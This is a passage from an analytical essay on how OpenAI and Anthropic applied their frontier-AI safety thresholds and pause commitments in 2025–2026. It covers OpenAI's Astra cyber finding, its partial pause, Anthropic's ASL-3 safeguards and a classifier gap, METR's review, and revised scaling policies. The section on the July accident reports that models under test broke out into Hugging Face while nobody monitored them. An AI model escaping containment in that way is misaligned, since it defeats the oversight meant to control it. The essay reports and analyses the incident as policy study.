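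OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and until 1 September the company had said only that Astra might have reached it. For models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical, the framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards. The halt also ends once OpenAI has specified suitable standards, which it could say it had done by September. Its 2025 summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, said that models reaching Critical need safeguards during development.

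But this defence makes the rule almost empty. If uncertainty doesn't require a halt, and the company resolves the uncertainty only once its safeguards are ready, no halt will ever be due. ControlAI is right about what the sentence in the framework requires for a Critical model, but OpenAI had reserved the right to judge whether a halt should start and to draft the terms for ending it.

Eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. The timing invites suspicion, but the revision need not weaken the rule. OpenAI said it wanted to cover training as well as release, and it had already introduced stricter monitoring. In November it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containing models during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse after release.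 The revised framework is best judged by whether it still names a condition under which all work on a model stops.

### The reported break-up of the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks.

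OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Neither side disputes that different people lead the work on different risks, so the disagreement is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

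Specialists who sit with the engineers may spot problems sooner and get them fixed more easily, while a separate team can look at all the risks together and has less reason to worry about delaying a product. The reorganisation, whatever its extent, didn't prevent OpenAI from raising the alarm about Astra a week or so later. The formal process also stayed in place, since the system card records that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation before the company's leaders approved the release. Outsiders can't tell whether a separate team would have recommended a longer pause.

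### The accident and the threshold

OpenAI's slowdown followed two events that news reports often treated as one. The first was the accident in July, when models under test broke into Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. The second was the finding about Astra's capabilities. For most of OpenAI's actions, its statements indicate which event it was responding to.

| Step | Prompted by |
|---|---|
| Pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The accident |
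| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The accident |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the strictest security requirements | The threshold |
| Monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, not just training and tests | The threshold |
| Holding back the largest run until 28 August | Not clearly one or the other |

The two-week pause, which made the headlines, began with the accident, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company had also begun slowing down before concluding anything about Astra. Earlier in the week of the announcement, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Reaching the threshold therefore seems to have extended and tightened a slowdown that the accident had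 started.

The accident may also have changed how OpenAI treated the threshold. Nobody was monitoring the escaped model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that has just made such a mistake has good reason to act on a capability it can't rule out. Without the accident, OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion about Astra but considered its existing security good enough.

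OpenAI had earlier responded to its High thresholds by adding safeguards, first in 2025 as its models approached that level in biology, and again in February 2026 when it released its first model at that level in cybersecurity. Axios thought the August announcement might be the first commitment by a leading developer to slow its own model because of cyber concerns. The earlier cases are an imperfect comparison because the rule for High models never called for a halt. They suggest that a written threshold can lead a company to add protections without an accident, but there is still no clear case of one stopping a large training run.

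### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic had acted on the same kind of uncertainty fifteen months before OpenAI. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. It therefore activated the protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which included classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) and stronger security against theft of the model.

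The written rule required a set of safeguards once a model could help such people. Anthropic had prepared them in advance, so it could activate them and release the model on the same day. No accident had prompted the activation. The rule did not require training to stop as long as the safeguards were ready, and the company's own executives judged that they were. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to the systems that handle its models. Judged by its timing, that revision is less believable than one made a year earlier.

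In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that were part of these safeguards, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web gave the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. So a company can recognise a trigger promptly, announce the right response and still fail to carry all of it out. Outsiders would probably never have known if Anthropic hadn't told them. A pause could also be carried out incompletely without outsiders knowing, if only the company's own employees checked that its machines were idle.

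### Deciding whether AI can do AI research

The threshold most relevant to a pause concerns AI that can do the work of AI researchers, because such a system could speed up the development of its successors. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

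METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because most of its tests had become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another. METR thought the survey results were weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

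A survey of 16 people can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten employees thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. The respondents also had to judge a model by how hard they found their own work, which Yudkowsky identified as a source of bad forecasts. Each respondent also worked for a company that had a great deal to lose if the answer was yes.

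METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed in the end because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public report of automated research. The survey was therefore a poor way to reach a conclusion that was probably right. METR also objected that the argument did not account for AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

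Under a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, the threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined factor of 9. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, or a factor of 81.

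In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed, as The Next Web reported. It still rated the risk as low, although rud.is detected "noticeably less conviction" than before. The tests had stopped showing improvement. A threshold based on the speed of progress avoids that problem, but people can measure the speed confidently only after some of the progress has happened. Anthropic allows for this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and acknowledges that an earlier, easier threshold might be sensible.

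Whether a model reaches OpenAI's self-improvement threshold depends heavily on how it is measured. OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Astra could find the cause of 78% of a set of real research bugs, many of which had taken experienced staff hours or days. OpenAI still placed it below High, partly because that score fell short of a mark the company had set in advance, but another reader could conclude from the same score that Astra met the definition.

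Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people make them, and it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. There is a reasonable case for the change, since almost any good reference tool gives some help and the shortage of experts is a real obstacle to making weapons. But the change also left Anthropic's existing models below the threshold. In August the company said these models might give significant help to the relevant people but did not meet the new definition, so they might well have met the old one.

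### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: in that case, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic removed the commitment in its revision of 24 February 2026.

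Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. A developer in the pause game that does not expect the others to pause would reason the same way.

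Anthropic still commits to delaying development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until the company can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A developer three months ahead of its rivals would therefore pause for about three months at most, and one in a close race wouldn't have to pause at all. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to the people running the company at the time.

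People disagreed about how much had changed. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had never described the old promise as depending on what other companies did, and called the move to a conditional policy "massive". A defender could answer that the company had said publicly from the beginning that it would revise the policy as it learned. That is true, but anyone who relied on the promise when dealing with Anthropic still lost something when the company revised it.

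The revision also added duties, in effect replacing a promise about what Anthropic would do with one about what it would disclose. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review it if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, the board and an independent trust must approve. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of the reports but, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was won over by how much the company disclosed, some of it "rather alarming".

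OpenAI's framework has a similar exception for competition. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are fairly strict, but each company's caution still depends on what the other does.

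### "Cannot rule out" as an alarm

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Help with known kinds of weapon | Automated AI research | Attacks on well-protected systems |
| **Finding** | Could not rule it out | Not reached | Could not rule it out, then reached |
| **Who judged** | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review by METR of the February finding | OpenAI |
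| **Response** | Filters and security | Continued work and published reports | Security, monitoring and a partial pause |
| **Rule afterwards** | Promise to pause removed | Thresholds still under revision | Rewrite announced |

Yudkowsky expected people to argue about every sign until it was too late. A "cannot rule out" standard is a sensible answer, because it lets a company act while the argument continues. OpenAI, for example, responded to Astra 25 days before announcing that the model was definitely Critical. The standard also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, much as Miotti and Wasil proposed.

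Companies have applied the standard unevenly. Anthropic acted in 2025 because its tests could no longer rule out that a model could help with weapons. In February 2026, most of its tests could no longer rule out that a model could automate research either, but Anthropic ruled this out based on a staff survey. The measures for the research threshold are far more demanding than filters and include ambitious security projects and comprehensive logging of AI development.

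It may be reasonable for a company to respond to "cannot rule out" with a small precaution and wait for better evidence before taking a large one. Suppose a dangerous capability would do 100 units of harm without precautions, and either filters or a halt would prevent that harm. If the filters would do 1 unit of harm themselves, they are worth adding when the chance of the capability is above 1%. If a halt would do 30 units, it is worth imposing only when the chance is above 30%. A company that puts the chance at 10% should therefore add the filters and keep working.

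But the phrase doesn't include a probability. One company might use it when it sees a 5% chance that a model has the capability, and another when it sees a 50% chance, so a rival can't tell how worried either company is. The phrase will also become less informative as tests become too easy, because developers will then be unable to rule out the capability in any new model. A joint trigger would need a stated probability or a particular test result, and a response proportionate to it.

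The companies' record therefore supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. The evidence remained open to dispute, especially the evidence about AI research. Both companies acted anyway, which showed that a written rule can make caution respectable before the evidence is conclusive. But the rules did not make either company accept a long halt, and the wish to keep up with competitors explains that better than his account of embarrassment does.

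### How rivals responded

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that with the safeguards it described, it did not need to pause its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that both companies were delaying some releases or restricting access to them, but that "neither is stopping".

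That headline is a small piece of evidence about social acceptability. To blink first is to lose a standoff, so even in August 2026 a journalist could present a pause as a kind of defeat. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, instead called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he was right, the company had a reason to pause that didn't depend on how frightened its leaders were, much as Grace's party guests had a reason to go outside for a drink.

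OpenAI's threshold applied only to OpenAI, and other developers had made no plan to act when it was reached. Anthropic had no rule that required it to respond. The thresholds in its July policy cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapon, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyber capability. Even if Anthropic had agreed with everything OpenAI wrote about Astra, its own framework would not have required it to do the same.

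On the day OpenAI reported its pause, Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported. A leading company can carry out a partial pause alone for a few weeks. It is much less clear that one would do so for six months, and the exceptions for competition in both companies' frameworks suggest that the companies doubt it too.

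The accident had a wider effect than the threshold did, helping to prompt the employees' petition and Amodei's call for a slowdown. One of his proposals has since made OpenAI's judgements easier to check. In November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If assessors like these also certified when a model had reached a threshold, rivals would no longer have to rely on a competitor's own report, but they would still need to have agreed beforehand that the finding applied to them.
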